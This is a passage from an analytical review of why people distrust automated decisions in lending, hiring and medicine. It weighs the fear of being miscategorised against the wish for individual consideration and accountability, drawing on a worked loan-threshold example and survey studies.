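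Neither paper by Knowles and her co-authors offers evidence on whether applicants take such a refusal as an insult. D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022) write in *The Empathy Gap* that people "inevitably" experience the label "too risky" as a judgement of their character. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment by Slepian and Ames, in which participants played a game involving trust and deception. Participants seemed to know how trustworthy they looked to others, and they behaved accordingly. This suggests that people are sensitive to distrust from those who can see them, but being judged by a lender's software is rather different.

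Some AI decisions also involve no judgement of character. D'Cruz and colleagues accept that a good track record is enough to justify trust in a system that looks for skin cancer in images. If fear of looking untrustworthy were the main cause of distrust, people should have little objection to such a system. British surveys only partly support this. People see more benefit in AI for cancer scans than for welfare claims, but they still tend to trust a doctor more than AI to detect skin cancer. The theory can't explain that preference, so at best it accounts for part of the distrust.

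### How caution leads to wrongful refusals

The statistical part of the theory concerns where an organisation puts its threshold. Suppose a bank knows how common each score is among applicants who would repay and among those who would not. To keep its expected losses as low as possible, it should grant a loan to someone with score *x* if

p(*x* | trustworthy) / p(*x* | untrustworthy) > (cost of wrongful grant × share untrustworthy) / (cost of wrongful refusal × share trustworthy)

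The left side is how many times more common the score is among people who would repay than among people who would not. The right side is the threshold this ratio must exceed. The threshold rises if defaults become more expensive or if more applicants would default.

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If the bank lends, its expected loss is the chance that this applicant defaults multiplied by the cost of a wrongful grant. If it refuses, its expected loss is the chance that she would have repaid multiplied by the cost of a wrongful refusal. The bank should lend when refusing has the higher expected loss. Bayes' theorem relates these chances to how common the score is in each group, and applying it to this comparison gives the rule above.

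The appendix to the 2022 paper swaps the two costs, which would make a bank more lenient when defaults became more expensive. This is evidently a mistake, because the graphs beside the formula show the opposite. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) gives the rule correctly. Kush Varshney worked on both papers, and the 2022 symbol for the cost of a wrongful refusal corresponds to the cost of a wrongful grant in the 2008 formulas, so he and his co-authors may have copied the rule without swapping the symbols.

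In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay. Their scores average +1, and the other 100 applicants' scores average −1. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The left side of the rule then equals e²ˣ, so the threshold is half the natural logarithm of the right side. If the two errors are equally bad, the right side is 100/900 and the threshold is −1.10.

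| The bank's costs and beliefs | Threshold | All refusals | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | −1.10 | 62 | 16 | 54 |
| A wrongful grant costs ten times as much | 0.05 | 240 | 155 | 15 |
| As above, and the bank wrongly believes that half the applicants would default | 1.15 | 602 | 504 | 2 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the risk to an applicant who would repay varies. Her chance of being wrongly refused is about 2% when the errors cost the same, 17% when defaults are ten times as costly, and 56% when the bank is also too pessimistic about its applicants.

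Knowles and colleagues call a system *distrustful* if it heavily penalises wrongful grants. The word describes how much risk the system's owners are willing to take on the people it judges.

A bank that refuses 155 good applicants because defaults are expensive is acting correctly by its own standards. If a wrongful refusal costs it one unit and a wrongful grant ten, its errors cost about 301 units, compared with 555 if it had kept the threshold of −1.10. The bank that wrongly expects half its applicants to default loses more, about 520 units. Varshney and Varshney prove that acting on a false belief about the share of applicants who will default always raises the expected loss. A bank therefore has a financial reason to correct its pessimism, but none to reduce the 155 wrongful refusals unless something makes it bear more of the harm they do to applicants.

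The number of good applicants a real lender turns down depends on its costs, which the theory doesn't specify. With the costs of $700 and $300 from Wattenberg and colleagues' loan example, 42 of 105 refusals here would be wrongful, so a smaller gap between the costs leads to far fewer wrongful refusals.

Knowles and colleagues add that distrustful systems react to weak signals that may have little to do with whether a person is trustworthy. The example shows one way this can happen. A default costs the bank ten times as much as a lost customer, so it refuses anyone with more than a one in eleven chance of defaulting. Since one applicant in ten would default, the bank would refuse an applicant if the model had no information about her. Someone who has never borrowed, or has just moved to the country, would therefore need some evidence in her favour to get a loan.

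The 2022 paper also claims that a strict threshold lies in a range of scores where correlations are more likely to be meaningless. This could be true if the builders had few past cases in that range to learn from, but it does not follow from the rule. A threshold of 0.05 lies between the averages of the two groups, where there are plenty of applicants.

### Why the mistakes last

Someone the bank refuses has no chance to repay a loan, which would improve her record and help the bank correct its model. The bank may even take many refusals as a sign that its model catches bad risks well. In the example, making the bank more cautious cuts the default rate on its loans from about 6% to 2%. Its managers would see this improvement in their accounts, but not the 155 wrongful refusals.

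One wrongful refusal can also lead to others, because landlords, insurers, phone companies and some employers use credit scores as well as lenders. If a woman misses several payments while she is in hospital, her score falls, and a landlord who checks it does not see why. *Humble AI* compares this to the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for explaining behaviour by a person's character when her circumstances were to blame.

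If the landlord turns her down, she may have to live in a poorer area, and another system may count her postcode against her. Similarly, a company might use software that rejects applicants who have been out of work for more than six months, on the assumption that other employers had good reasons not to hire them. Each refusal makes the next one more likely, though neither paper measures how often such chains occur.

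In the theory's last step, these refusals lead to distrust of AI in general. Someone whom AI systems repeatedly misjudge may come to resent them, dwell on the injury, and stop looking for innocent explanations. She may become demoralised and stop trying to show that she is reliable. She may also feel contempt, which tends to be for the whole of a thing rather than one fault in it. D'Cruz describes a related tendency, which the philosopher Karen Jones calls spillover, for distrust to spread from its original target to others nearby. In this way, a refusal by one lender's system could lead someone to distrust every AI system.

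Knowles and colleagues see evidence of this spread in the BCS poll. But respondents to later British surveys distinguish between uses of AI more sharply than they would if they regarded all AI as one enemy. Spillover does not seem to describe the public as a whole, though it may still describe people who have been refused several times.

The emotional steps also require people to know, or at least believe, that a computer judged them, as the 2022 paper largely accepts. Many people do not know when this has happened, but they can learn to fear such errors from other people's cases. The paper cites the widely publicised Dutch welfare scandal and British Post Office case.

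### The human lender

The most serious objection is that the threshold rule applies equally to people. If a loan officer's decisions carried the same costs as the software's, and the officer was equally good at telling applicants apart, the officer would use the same threshold and wrongly refuse as many of them. The theory therefore gives applicants a reason to distrust cautious lenders, but not yet a reason to prefer a cautious human to a cautious machine.

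Bansak and Paulson found that respondents preferred human decision-makers even when error rates were equal, which makes this objection harder to answer. If the respondents believed the figures, the number of wrongful refusals cannot explain that preference.

People can also be worse than machines at this kind of judgement. The flight attendant who turned away a doctor, for example, was not using an algorithm. Varshney and Varshney describe a referee deciding whether a player committed a foul. Some players foul more often than others, but the referee cannot remember every player's record, so he sorts them into a few levels of dirtiness and judges each player by their level. They use this idea to model how people discriminate in segregated societies.

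*Why People Trust*, an article in a psychology journal, adds evidence on both sides. People underestimate how trustworthy others are, which would lead to the mistake in the table's last row in the lending example. Yet they trust strangers surprisingly often because they feel a social obligation to. An applicant might hope that a loan officer would feel some of that obligation to her, though he is lending the bank's money and has to follow its rules.

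To explain why people distrust AI more than they distrust loan officers, defenders of the theory need to identify something that gets worse when a machine decides. One possibility is that many organisations may use the same score. If three lenders use the score with the stricter threshold of 0.05 from the example, all three will wrongly refuse the same 155 people. If three loan officers made this mistake just as often but independently, all three would refuse only about five of the people who would repay. An applicant whom one officer misjudged could therefore try another bank, while an applicant with a bad score might find no other lender willing to approve the loan.

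This is a good reason to worry more about shared scores than about individual officers. But loan officers don't make independent mistakes, since they may share prejudices and read the same credit file. Lenders could also use separate AI systems built on different data. The reply is therefore strongest for dominant credit agencies such as SCHUFA, and it explains public opinion only if people know how widely organisations share scores.

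Another reply concerns secrecy. *Humble AI* suggests that people who cannot find out why a system refused them may explain the refusal by drawing on other injustices they have suffered. OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, could not find out which facts had counted against her. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' views of AI bias, participants thought that distrust becomes rational when people repeatedly meet biased or unexplained results. They also thought that calling AI neutral can make matters worse, because people suspect that technical language is hiding discrimination. These are professionals' impressions of how others feel, so they make the explanation plausible but do not show how common the reaction is.

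Human decisions can be as hard to understand as AI decisions. A loan officer may act on a hunch he could not put into words, while a bank could publish a simple scoring formula in full. If people distrust AI because they cannot see how it decides, they should also object to unexplained human decisions, and mind AI less when it comes with reasons they can check.

Some people may also distrust the organisation behind the system. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that good design alone should not persuade people to trust a system if they have reason to believe that someone is using it against their interests. This fits the BCS poll, which asked about named organisations, and the lending example, in which the bank chose the costs that led to the refusals. But a bank that uses software against its applicants' interests could give its staff the same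 instructions, so this reply explains distrust of the bank better than it explains a preference for its staff over its software.

### What a machine may fail to excuse

D'Cruz and colleagues offer a reply that does separate humans from machines. They argue that judging whether someone is trustworthy requires empathy, meaning the ability to take up that person's point of view, and that AI lacks it. Knowing only whether a friend collected you from the airport, for example, could mislead you about his reliability. If he didn't come because he had to rush his partner to hospital, he has not shown himself to be unreliable. If he came only because a radio programme happened to remind him, he was lucky, and you may trust him less next time.

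Their main example is a letter that the *Guardian*'s consumer column published in 2020. The writer, GH, had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was in an abusive relationship. Her only income was maternity pay, which went straight to her partner, and her bank registered a default. After leaving him, she learned of the default and began repaying £60 a month, but her low credit score kept her from buying a home. The columnist, Anna Tims, saw that the abuse excused the missed payments.

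A model with enough data might learn that payments missed during an abusive relationship are a poor guide to what a person will do afterwards. But it would take the abuse into account only if that improved the forecast. If people who had escaped abuse defaulted as often as others with the same record, the model would still mark GH down, even though she had done nothing blameworthy. Better data would not solve this problem, because whether GH deserves blame is a different question from whether she will repay.

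D'Cruz and colleagues accept that algorithms will often forecast better than people. They cite research in which a simple model, using only a defendant's age and past missed court dates, predicted better than almost all human bail judges who would fail to appear in court. They also accept that people empathise more easily with members of their own group. They argue that a person can admit all this and still reasonably want someone who can recognise an excuse. This would help explain Bansak and Paulson's result.

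Empathy protects an applicant only if the person who feels it is allowed to change the decision, and many bank employees are not. Tims had no money at stake when she sympathised with GH. A loan officer who felt the same sympathy might still have to refuse GH because the bank's policy required it.

It is also no longer safe to assume that software cannot recognise an excuse. *The Empathy Gap* came out in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT, and a current chatbot can read a letter like GH's and explain why abuse excuses a missed payment. D'Cruz and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that only real empathy gives people grounds for trust, and that a system that merely appears to have it may win trust it does not deserve. *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (2024) extends the discussion to large language models. For the person being assessed, though, it may matter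 less whether a system feels anything than whether it takes her circumstances into account, and most scoring models still receive only the record of payments.

People also disagree about whether they want empathy from whoever decides. In *In AI We Trust?* (2019), some participants who considered criminal sentencing trusted AI more because emotion would not sway it as it might a judge. Others thought that something without compassion or a moral compass should not sentence anyone. Nobody raised empathy or morality in the study's lower-stakes scenario. The lack of empathy may therefore matter a great deal to some people in serious cases, but it is unlikely to explain distrust of AI in general.

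If the theory has to rely on empathy to answer the objection about human lenders, it becomes more like the view that people want a person to look at their case. But in Knowles and colleagues' theory, the applicant wants a human because a human might see that she is trustworthy, whereas someone who wants a human to answer for the decision could want one even if she expected the same refusal.

### What later research has tested

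Nobody appears to have tested directly whether fear of miscategorisation causes people to distrust AI. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, including Knowles, 2025) is the nearest attempt. The team worked with a hiring platform whose software scores job candidates and shows recruiters the highest scorers.

To test how firm these rankings were, they repeatedly hid random parts of each candidate's information, rescored the candidate, and calculated the range of places each person might occupy. They assumed 1,000 candidates for each job and a recruiter who would look at fifty. Most candidates' ranges overlapped so much that the software could not really tell them apart. For fifteen of the sixteen job listings in the results, the original ranking and the one that allowed for uncertainty shared fewer than half of their top candidates. For one business development job,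 they shared none.

This supports the idea that a precise-looking score can shut people out for no good reason. It doesn't show how many of those people deserved an interview, because nobody knows who would have done the job well. The method may also cause some of the disagreement, since removing an important part of a CV may reasonably change how a model ranks someone.

Nair and colleagues then discussed the design with thirty recruiters, human resources staff and policy makers, who were receptive to its main idea. One participant warned that if the software listed uncertain cases separately, recruiters might mistake its uncertainty for a problem with the candidates. A statistical limitation could then turn into a judgement of a person. No applicants took part, and the researchers left the effect on trust for future studies.

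### How this fear differs from doubt

Fear of a wrongful refusal is partly doubt about how well a system works, so evidence for one view can look like evidence for the other. Their predictions differ most clearly when two systems are equally accurate but make different mistakes. A bank that lent to all 1,000 applicants in the example would decide correctly on 90% of them, because 900 would repay. A bank with a threshold of −0.40 would also decide correctly on 90%, wrongly refusing 73 applicants and wrongly lending to 27. People who cared only about overall accuracy should trust the two banks equally, while those who feared miscategorisation and expected to repay should prefer the bank that lends to everyone.

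The fear of being miscategorised is closer to doubt about performance if people's doubts are about their own cases. An applicant who intends to repay might reason that the stricter bank misjudges about 8% of people like her, and the other bank none. That is a belief about performance, and better evidence could change it. To this extent, her fear is a form of doubt about one of the two errors, wrongly refusing a loan.

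Both views also predict that a better model will usually reassure people. If the bank collected more useful information, so that the two groups' scores averaged +2 and −2, wrongful refusals would fall from 155 to 22, even with defaults still ten times as costly. The two views make different predictions if the bank uses its better model to become stricter, because overall accuracy could then rise while good applicants were at least as likely to be refused as before.

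On Knowles and colleagues' theory, people not only doubt AI decisions but also feel hurt by how they are judged. Suppose a bank turns down two equally good applicants, one because it has run out of money to lend and the other because its system has wrongly marked her as a bad risk. If people mind only the practical loss, both should react in much the same way. If the theory is right, the applicant wrongly marked as a bad risk should be angrier and less willing to deal with such a system again. An experiment could test this without changing how accurate the system is.

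The two views also differ on what happens after an organisation fixes its system. Doubt should fade as people see good results, but resentment and contempt may not, because they make people less willing to consider the evidence. D'Cruz notes that distrust can outlast the belief behind it, so someone may accept that another person is trustworthy and still be too anxious to rely on him. If distrust of AI works the same way, people who were wrongly refused should be slower to trust an improved system than people who merely expected it to be inaccurate.

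Neither view easily explains why some people dislike a system because they expect it to judge them correctly. Some of the weaker applicants in Liu and Häubl's research may have felt this way. Applicants who thought their grades understated their ability did fear being miscategorised, but others may have known that a refusal would be fair and hoped that a human would be more lenient.

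## The view that people want an accountable person to look at their case

People can object to an automated decision even when it is correct. Suppose a woman who has missed several payments and expects to miss more applies for a loan, and a scoring model turns her down. The model has classified her correctly, and proof of its accuracy would only confirm the refusal. She may still resent that nobody at the bank asked why she missed the payments, and that she can't find anyone who will take responsibility for the decision.

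The third explanation of distrust combines two wishes, one for individual consideration and one for accountability. A bank could satisfy either without the other. An employee could listen to an applicant's whole story and then send an unsigned refusal, or a named manager could take full responsibility for a refusal based only on the applicant's score.

### Equally accurate doctors and machines

Much of the evidence about individual consideration comes from medicine. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments on whether people would accept care from an automated provider. In most of them, participants read that the human and the machine were equally accurate. They were still less likely to use the machine, and they would pay more to switch from the machine to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

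The researchers attributed people's reluctance to use automated care to uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will miss what is unusual about them. In one experiment, participants who considered themselves more unique were more reluctant to use the machine. In another, the researchers measured the worry itself and found that it statistically accounted for the reluctance. The reluctance disappeared when they described the automated care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, and when the machine only supported a human's decision.

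Three of these experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, included versions in which the machine had a better record than the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, showed that participants on average preferred the machine in all of these versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the machine, the averages ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. Participants did, however, favour a better machine less strongly than they favoured a better human over a worse one. Some later articles wrongly cite the experiments as evidence that people resist medical AI even when it is more accurate than a doctor.

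Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. They argued that people weigh whether the provider is human against accuracy, price and other things. When participants in one experiment chose between providers that differed in all three, having a human mattered slightly more than accuracy and far more than price. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range could easily have made accuracy matter more than having a human. Participants also varied so much that a sizeable minority probably preferred the machine.

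The experiment about care for someone else is the most revealing, though it is hard to interpret. If participants had thought that machines handle unusual patients badly, they should have worried about other patients too. Perhaps they considered themselves unusual and everyone else average, and so doubted the machine's accuracy only for people like themselves. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, similarly argue that uniqueness neglect implies distrust of the accuracy figures. Or perhaps participants disliked being treated as a standard case and minded less when it happened to someone else. Only the second explanation would make the wish for individual consideration more than a wish for accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

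The result also fits poorly with the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues, where the most common reason for preferring a judge was that judges can decide case by case, even though the defendants were strangers to the participants.

The success of "personalised" care suggests that a machine can sometimes satisfy the wish for individual consideration. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI only for tasks that seemed to need little personal treatment.

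### Reduced to a number

Google's analytics department once proposed using algorithms to make hiring and promotion decisions. Managers could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the company's engineers rejected the idea. The head of the department concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions". Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) recount this episode in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* and report five experiments on why employees might react this way. They argue that people expect an algorithm to leave out qualities that are hard to count, and so to miss the context needed to interpret the rest.

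In the first experiment, 199 online workers read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. Those who read that managers had chosen the staff rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.21 for those who read that an algorithm had. Participants thought the algorithm took more factors into account than the managers did and gave similar weight to facts such as hours worked, but less weight to qualities such as leadership.

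The researchers found no significant difference between promotions and layoffs in how much the algorithm reduced perceived fairness. Fear of a damaging label does not easily explain why people think it less fair for an algorithm to choose whom to promote. That fear may still play a part, since a company that promotes half its staff passes over the rest.

In the second experiment, 1,654 employees of a large private university read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Some read that an algorithm would decide, and others that a human resources team would. The description emphasised either numbers, such as hours worked and profitability, or personal qualities, such as leadership and potential.

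Employees rated the algorithm as less fair than the team, but only by 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. Emphasising numbers instead of personal qualities lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the algorithm or the team was deciding. Together, these effects imply that employees would rate an algorithm that considered leadership and potential slightly above a team that counted hours and profits. The difference is too small to rely on, but it suggests that the complaint about being reduced to a number is at least as much about judging people by numbers as about having an algorithm decide.

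The next two experiments changed how much humans were involved and what information the evaluator had. In one, about bonuses, participants thought it fairer for staff to lead the decision than an algorithm, even if staff could adjust the algorithm's results by up to 10%. In the other, students read about performance reviews in which employees could record a video explaining the challenges they had faced. The students still expected an algorithm to lose more information than a manager would, and were more likely to feel that the algorithm would "just reduce me to a number".

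In the last experiment, 213 students prepared for a recorded interview that they believed could lead to job opportunities. When they knew little about the assessment, they rated a human and an algorithm about equally fair. A description of what the evaluator would look for made the human seem fairer but did not improve ratings of the algorithm. Students seem to have doubted that an algorithm could properly use the information even if it had it.

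Because that is a belief about what algorithms can do, much of this evidence also fits the view that people doubt the technology. Newman and colleagues think their participants were more concerned about incomplete information than about disrespect. They add that an employee who loses a promotion because the process ignored relevant facts will probably feel disrespected too. Their experiments did not measure respect, so they cannot show how much respect matters when people have no complaint about accuracy.

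### Correct but still offensive

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, came closer to addressing dignity. They asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about fictional decisions made by computer systems. The decisions were about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and all went against the person affected.

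The participant whose remark gave the paper its title objected that the system had ignored a man's actual ability and success. Another said sarcastically that an automatic refusal of promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee". A third said there was "no sense of negotiation". A fourth thought it might be unfair to judge an applicant by comparison with other people, because "he isn't the same person".

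The second and third complaints would apply even if the decisions were right. Psychologists who study justice distinguish whether someone got the outcome she deserved from whether the decision maker treated her with dignity and respect, which they call interactional justice. An applicant who would have defaulted was not wrongly refused, but she can still complain that the bank did not treat her as a person with something to say.

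This explanation and the fear of miscategorisation differ on how people would react to a wrongful refusal by an official who listened carefully. Someone who mainly wanted a hearing should find it easier to accept than the same refusal from a formula. If the hurt comes from being marked as untrustworthy, the official's refusal might be worse, because the official heard her story and still did not trust her.

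Almost all participants thought it very unfair for a computer to choose which passengers lose their seats on an overbooked flight, a decision that need not imply anything about a passenger's character. But they may have been objecting to overbooking itself, which would be just as annoying if an airline employee chose the passengers.

The study has no comparison with human decision makers, so it can't show that people would object less to an official who used the same statistics. The researchers also left out survey questions about interactional justice, such as whether people had been able to express their views, because participants in early tests had struggled to apply them to a decision by a computer. The larger, later online experiments, with 390 participants in total, therefore did not measure the kind of unfairness that had come up in the interviews.

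### Who answers for the decision

One participant in the interviews found it hard to say whether a computer's decision was fair, because a computer only does what someone tells it to do. Starke and colleagues, citing a 2018 study by Lee, list lack of agency among the reasons algorithms might be less biased than people. But if software has no agency, an applicant who wants someone to answer for a decision has to look for the person who gave the instructions, and may not be able to hold that person responsible.

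An accountable person may be hard to find when one company calculates the credit score and another refuses the loan, as in the SCHUFA case. A loan officer who decided alone could at least give the applicant reasons, though they might be poor.

Knowles and Richards, two of the four researchers behind the theory of miscategorisation, had offered an explanation based on accountability a year earlier. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), they argue that the public distrusts AI because it sees no effective system of rules to guarantee that AI is trustworthy. They start from a common account of trust between colleagues, in which a person judges whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and honest, decides whether to risk relying on him, and then acts on that decision.

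Members of the public cannot go through these steps with AI. They lack the expertise to assess a system and often do not know that they are dealing with one. They may not understand the risks, and they usually cannot opt out. The number of systems also keeps growing, so even an expert could not check every one that affects her.

Knowles and Richards conclude that people must trust or distrust AI as a whole, much as they do medicine. A patient who trusts a doctor she has never met assumes that someone else has checked his qualifications, and that someone could stop him from practising if he harmed his patients. Knowles and Richards write of trusting AI "as an institution", by which they mean trusting the rules and the bodies that enforce them, rather than the companies that make or use AI.

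Such trust requires accepted standards for trustworthy AI, someone with the power to enforce them, and signs by which the public can recognise that a system meets them. The standards lose their force if nobody punishes companies that break them. If many companies certified their own products, trust could even fall, because the public would see no independent authority behind the certificates.

Auditors need detailed records of how a system works, but Knowles and Richards think that explaining its inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it may suggest that people have to judge for themselves whether each system is safe. Similarly, a bank customer does not expect to inspect the bank's accounts, and might worry if the bank asked her to.

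The paper is theoretical and does not test any of this, but some survey evidence fits it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of people in its 2024 survey with the Alan Turing Institute said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the earlier survey. However, people are not always good at predicting what would reassure them. People who doubt the technology might also welcome regulation because they expect it to prevent mistakes.

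### Distrust of companies and the government

In a late 2025 poll, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 84% of the public feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* quotes Nuala Polo, who leads the institute's UK public policy work, as saying that people who don't trust policy to protect them are less likely to adopt new technology.

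The blog Mr Branding (2025), which reposted the findings, reports that distrust was highest for social media companies, which 69% of people did not trust to act in the public's interest. The figure was 59% for the government and 51% for large technology companies. A headline in the same post reports that 44% did trust technology companies and that 89% supported independent oversight of AI. TechRound reports that fair treatment was the top priority people expected AI systems to have.

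People had some grounds for doubting the government. Parker, a member of the institute's staff, points out in the opinion piece *Great public expectations* that before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, it had not proposed a bill, and the technology secretary had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one.

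These results support the claim by Knowles and Richards that people see no reliable authority over AI. They are weaker evidence of how people view AI decisions on matters such as loans and benefits, since someone may fear that ministers are too close to technology companies without having a view on how her bank calculates credit scores. The institute also campaigns for stronger regulation, so it had reason to ask about the failings of the current approach.

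Discussions with members of the public better illustrate how distrust of a company can affect a public service. Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted*, which draws on the institute's work, quotes a participant who thought that large companies did not have patients' best interests at heart. Another worried that fines might be too small to matter to a large technology company. Participants also wanted the NHS to recognise the value of its health data and protect it from exploitation.

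Far more people trust the NHS in general than trust its use of algorithms. This may be partly because some people trust their hospital but distrust the company that supplies its software. The BCS poll named organisations that use algorithms but not their suppliers, so it can't show how many people think this way.

Trust in an institution can also increase trust in the AI it uses. Biały and colleagues suggest in their review that people may trust a diagnostic system partly because they trust the health service that uses it, and not only because it seems accurate. They found that people view AI associated with care, as in hospitals and schools, differently from AI associated with control, as in policing.

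In DSIT's 2025/26 survey, people were almost as comfortable with businesses using data as with the public sector using it. This suggests that distrust of organisations is not the whole explanation, because if it were, people should be much more comfortable with some organisations than with others, even when a question does not mention AI. But they may have worried less about who was using the data because they were told it would lead to better decisions.

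### Officials who also go by the rules

Human officials sort people into categories too. A benefits officer checks whether a claimant's income is below a limit, and a loan officer may have to refuse anyone with a recent default. If people object to being sorted this way, they should also object to much of what banks and governments did before computers.

People also object, to some extent, to impersonal decisions made by humans. In the university experiment by Newman and colleagues, employees also thought a human team was less fair when it based its decisions on numbers. The same paper cites research from 2003 in which job candidates disliked structured recruitment when it made them feel like "a number". These findings support the idea that people want individual consideration, but an objection to impersonal methods explains why people dislike bureaucracy in general. It explains a preference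 for humans over AI only if people expect AI to be more impersonal.

Many people also accept credit scores, which summarise a person in a single number. One participant interviewed by Binns and colleagues complained that a bank had not considered an applicant's credit score. Another understood why a young man would pay more for car insurance, since young men have more accidents.

People seem to mind some kinds of sorting more than others. Some participants were more comfortable with judging a person by his own past than by other people's. One agreed with refusing a loan to an applicant with existing debts, reasoning that he had shown he could not repay. Participants were also more willing to accept a refusal if the applicant could have acted differently, and objected to using facts such as birthplace or gender. A credit score may seem fairer because it looks like a record of one's own conduct.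 But it also depends on other people's conduct, so some of this acceptance may rest on a misunderstanding.

People may also be mistaken about how humans make decisions. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. A patient may therefore prefer a doctor because the doctor's reasoning seems familiar, even if the patient knows little about it.

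This weakens the case for human decisions more than it weakens the explanation of why people want them, since a false belief can still cause distrust. A patient can also question a doctor whose reasoning she doesn't understand, and complain if his answers are poor. She doesn't need to know in advance how he thinks to hold him accountable in this way.

People also expect fair procedures to be consistent and free of bias, which individual consideration may not be. An official who makes an exception for a persuasive applicant may refuse another who has an equally good excuse but explains it badly. People who expect prejudice from officials may reasonably prefer a formula. The wish for a personal hearing is therefore likely to be strongest among people who expect the official to be sympathetic.

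The accountability explanation has a similar problem to the theory of miscategorisation. Someone who distrusts her bank should distrust its loan officers as well as its software. Knowles and Richards suggest that software might still be worse because discrimination by an AI system can be harder to detect. The system may use facts that nobody would recognise as stand-ins for race or sex. People are then less likely to go to court, and the laws meant to protect them are harder to enforce. But this explains public distrust of AI only if people have some sense that such cases are hard to win.

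### What each part predicts

A person may want both individual consideration and accountability, but the two wishes lead to different predictions about what would reduce distrust. The table shows what should happen if only one of them mattered.

| Change | If people want individual consideration | If people want accountability |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes fewer mistakes | Little effect | Little effect |
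| The system asks about a person's circumstances and takes them into account | Distrust falls | Little effect |
| An official applies the same formula and must justify the result | Little effect | Distrust falls |
| A regulator can inspect the system and punish its misuse | Little effect | Distrust falls |

The second row matters more now than when most of these experiments took place, because current chatbots can ask about a person's circumstances and respond to the answers. A lender that used such a chatbot well could satisfy many people without involving an employee if they mainly want their case considered, whether by a person or a machine, but not if they want a person to answer for the decision.

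The two wishes should also be strongest in different people. Those who see themselves as unusual should care most about individual consideration, as in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues. A wish for accountability should be strongest among people who distrust the government and large companies. Pickering and colleagues found a link between trust in the government and trust in AI, which fits this second prediction, but people who trust the government may also be more likely to believe official assurances that AI works.

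People can want to be heard and to have someone take responsibility even when a decision is correct, so studying correct refusals is the best way to distinguish this view from the other two. Researchers could take applicants who accept that they did not qualify for a loan, and vary whether anyone heard their explanation and whether a named person took responsibility. If people only doubt the technology or fear being miscategorised, these differences should not matter much to these applicants.

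## What people say when asked for their reasons

The reasons people give for objecting to automated decisions include all three explanations, along with some that fit none of them. The most detailed accounts come from Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, a 2018 survey in which Americans could explain their objections in their own words. The survey predates ChatGPT by about four years, so it can't show how people see current AI.

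Pew described four systems modelled on technology already in use. A personal finance score used many kinds of behaviour, not only financial, to help businesses decide whom to offer loans and other services. A parole score compared prisoners with other people convicted of crimes to help decide whether to release them. One hiring program scored videos of job interviews, and another forwarded only the CVs that scored above a threshold.

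| System | Would be effective | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance score | 54% | 31% | 68% |
| Video interview analysis | 39% | 32% | 67% |
| CV screening | 47% | 41% | over 50% |
| Parole score | 49% | 42% | 56% |

At least 23% of Americans thought the finance score would be effective but did not call it acceptable. Only 32% thought it would be fair to consumers. Doubt that the score works can't easily explain the gap between effectiveness and acceptability, though a score can help a business find good customers and still be wrong about many of the people it rejects.

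Opinions also depended on what the score was used to decide. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to call the finance score fair (45% versus 25%) but also more likely to call the parole score unfair (61% versus 49%), a pattern that a general dislike of computers would not produce.

### Reasons in people's own words

Pew grouped the reasons people gave. The table sorts the main groups by the explanation of distrust they fit best. The percentages are of people who called each system unacceptable.

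| Closest view | Finance score | Parole score | Video interviews | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about accuracy | 20%: online data misrepresent people; 9%: online habits say nothing about credit | – | 20%: it won't work | 16%: CVs are a poor guide, or people can game the system |
| Fear of a wrong or unfair label | 15%: unfair or discriminatory | 9%: bias or profiling | 14%: unfair; 13%: it would overlook talented people | 23%: unfair, or it would miss the best person |
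| Wish for individual consideration or a human | – | 26%: every case is different; 25%: people change, or the information may be poor; 12%: too little human involvement | 16%: humans should interview humans | 36%: it removes the human element |
| Other | 26%: privacy | – | – | – |

The most common objection varied across the four systems. The wish for a human or for individual consideration was most common for parole and CV screening, while privacy was the largest single objection to the finance score. Even the common reasons came from a minority of the public. For example, the 26% of objectors to the parole system who said that every case is different make up about 15% of all Americans.

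People who accepted the systems were more likely to talk about performance. Of those who accepted the finance score, 31% said it would help companies find good customers. But 13% of those who accepted the parole score did so on the condition that it would be only one part of the decision.

### One answer, several explanations

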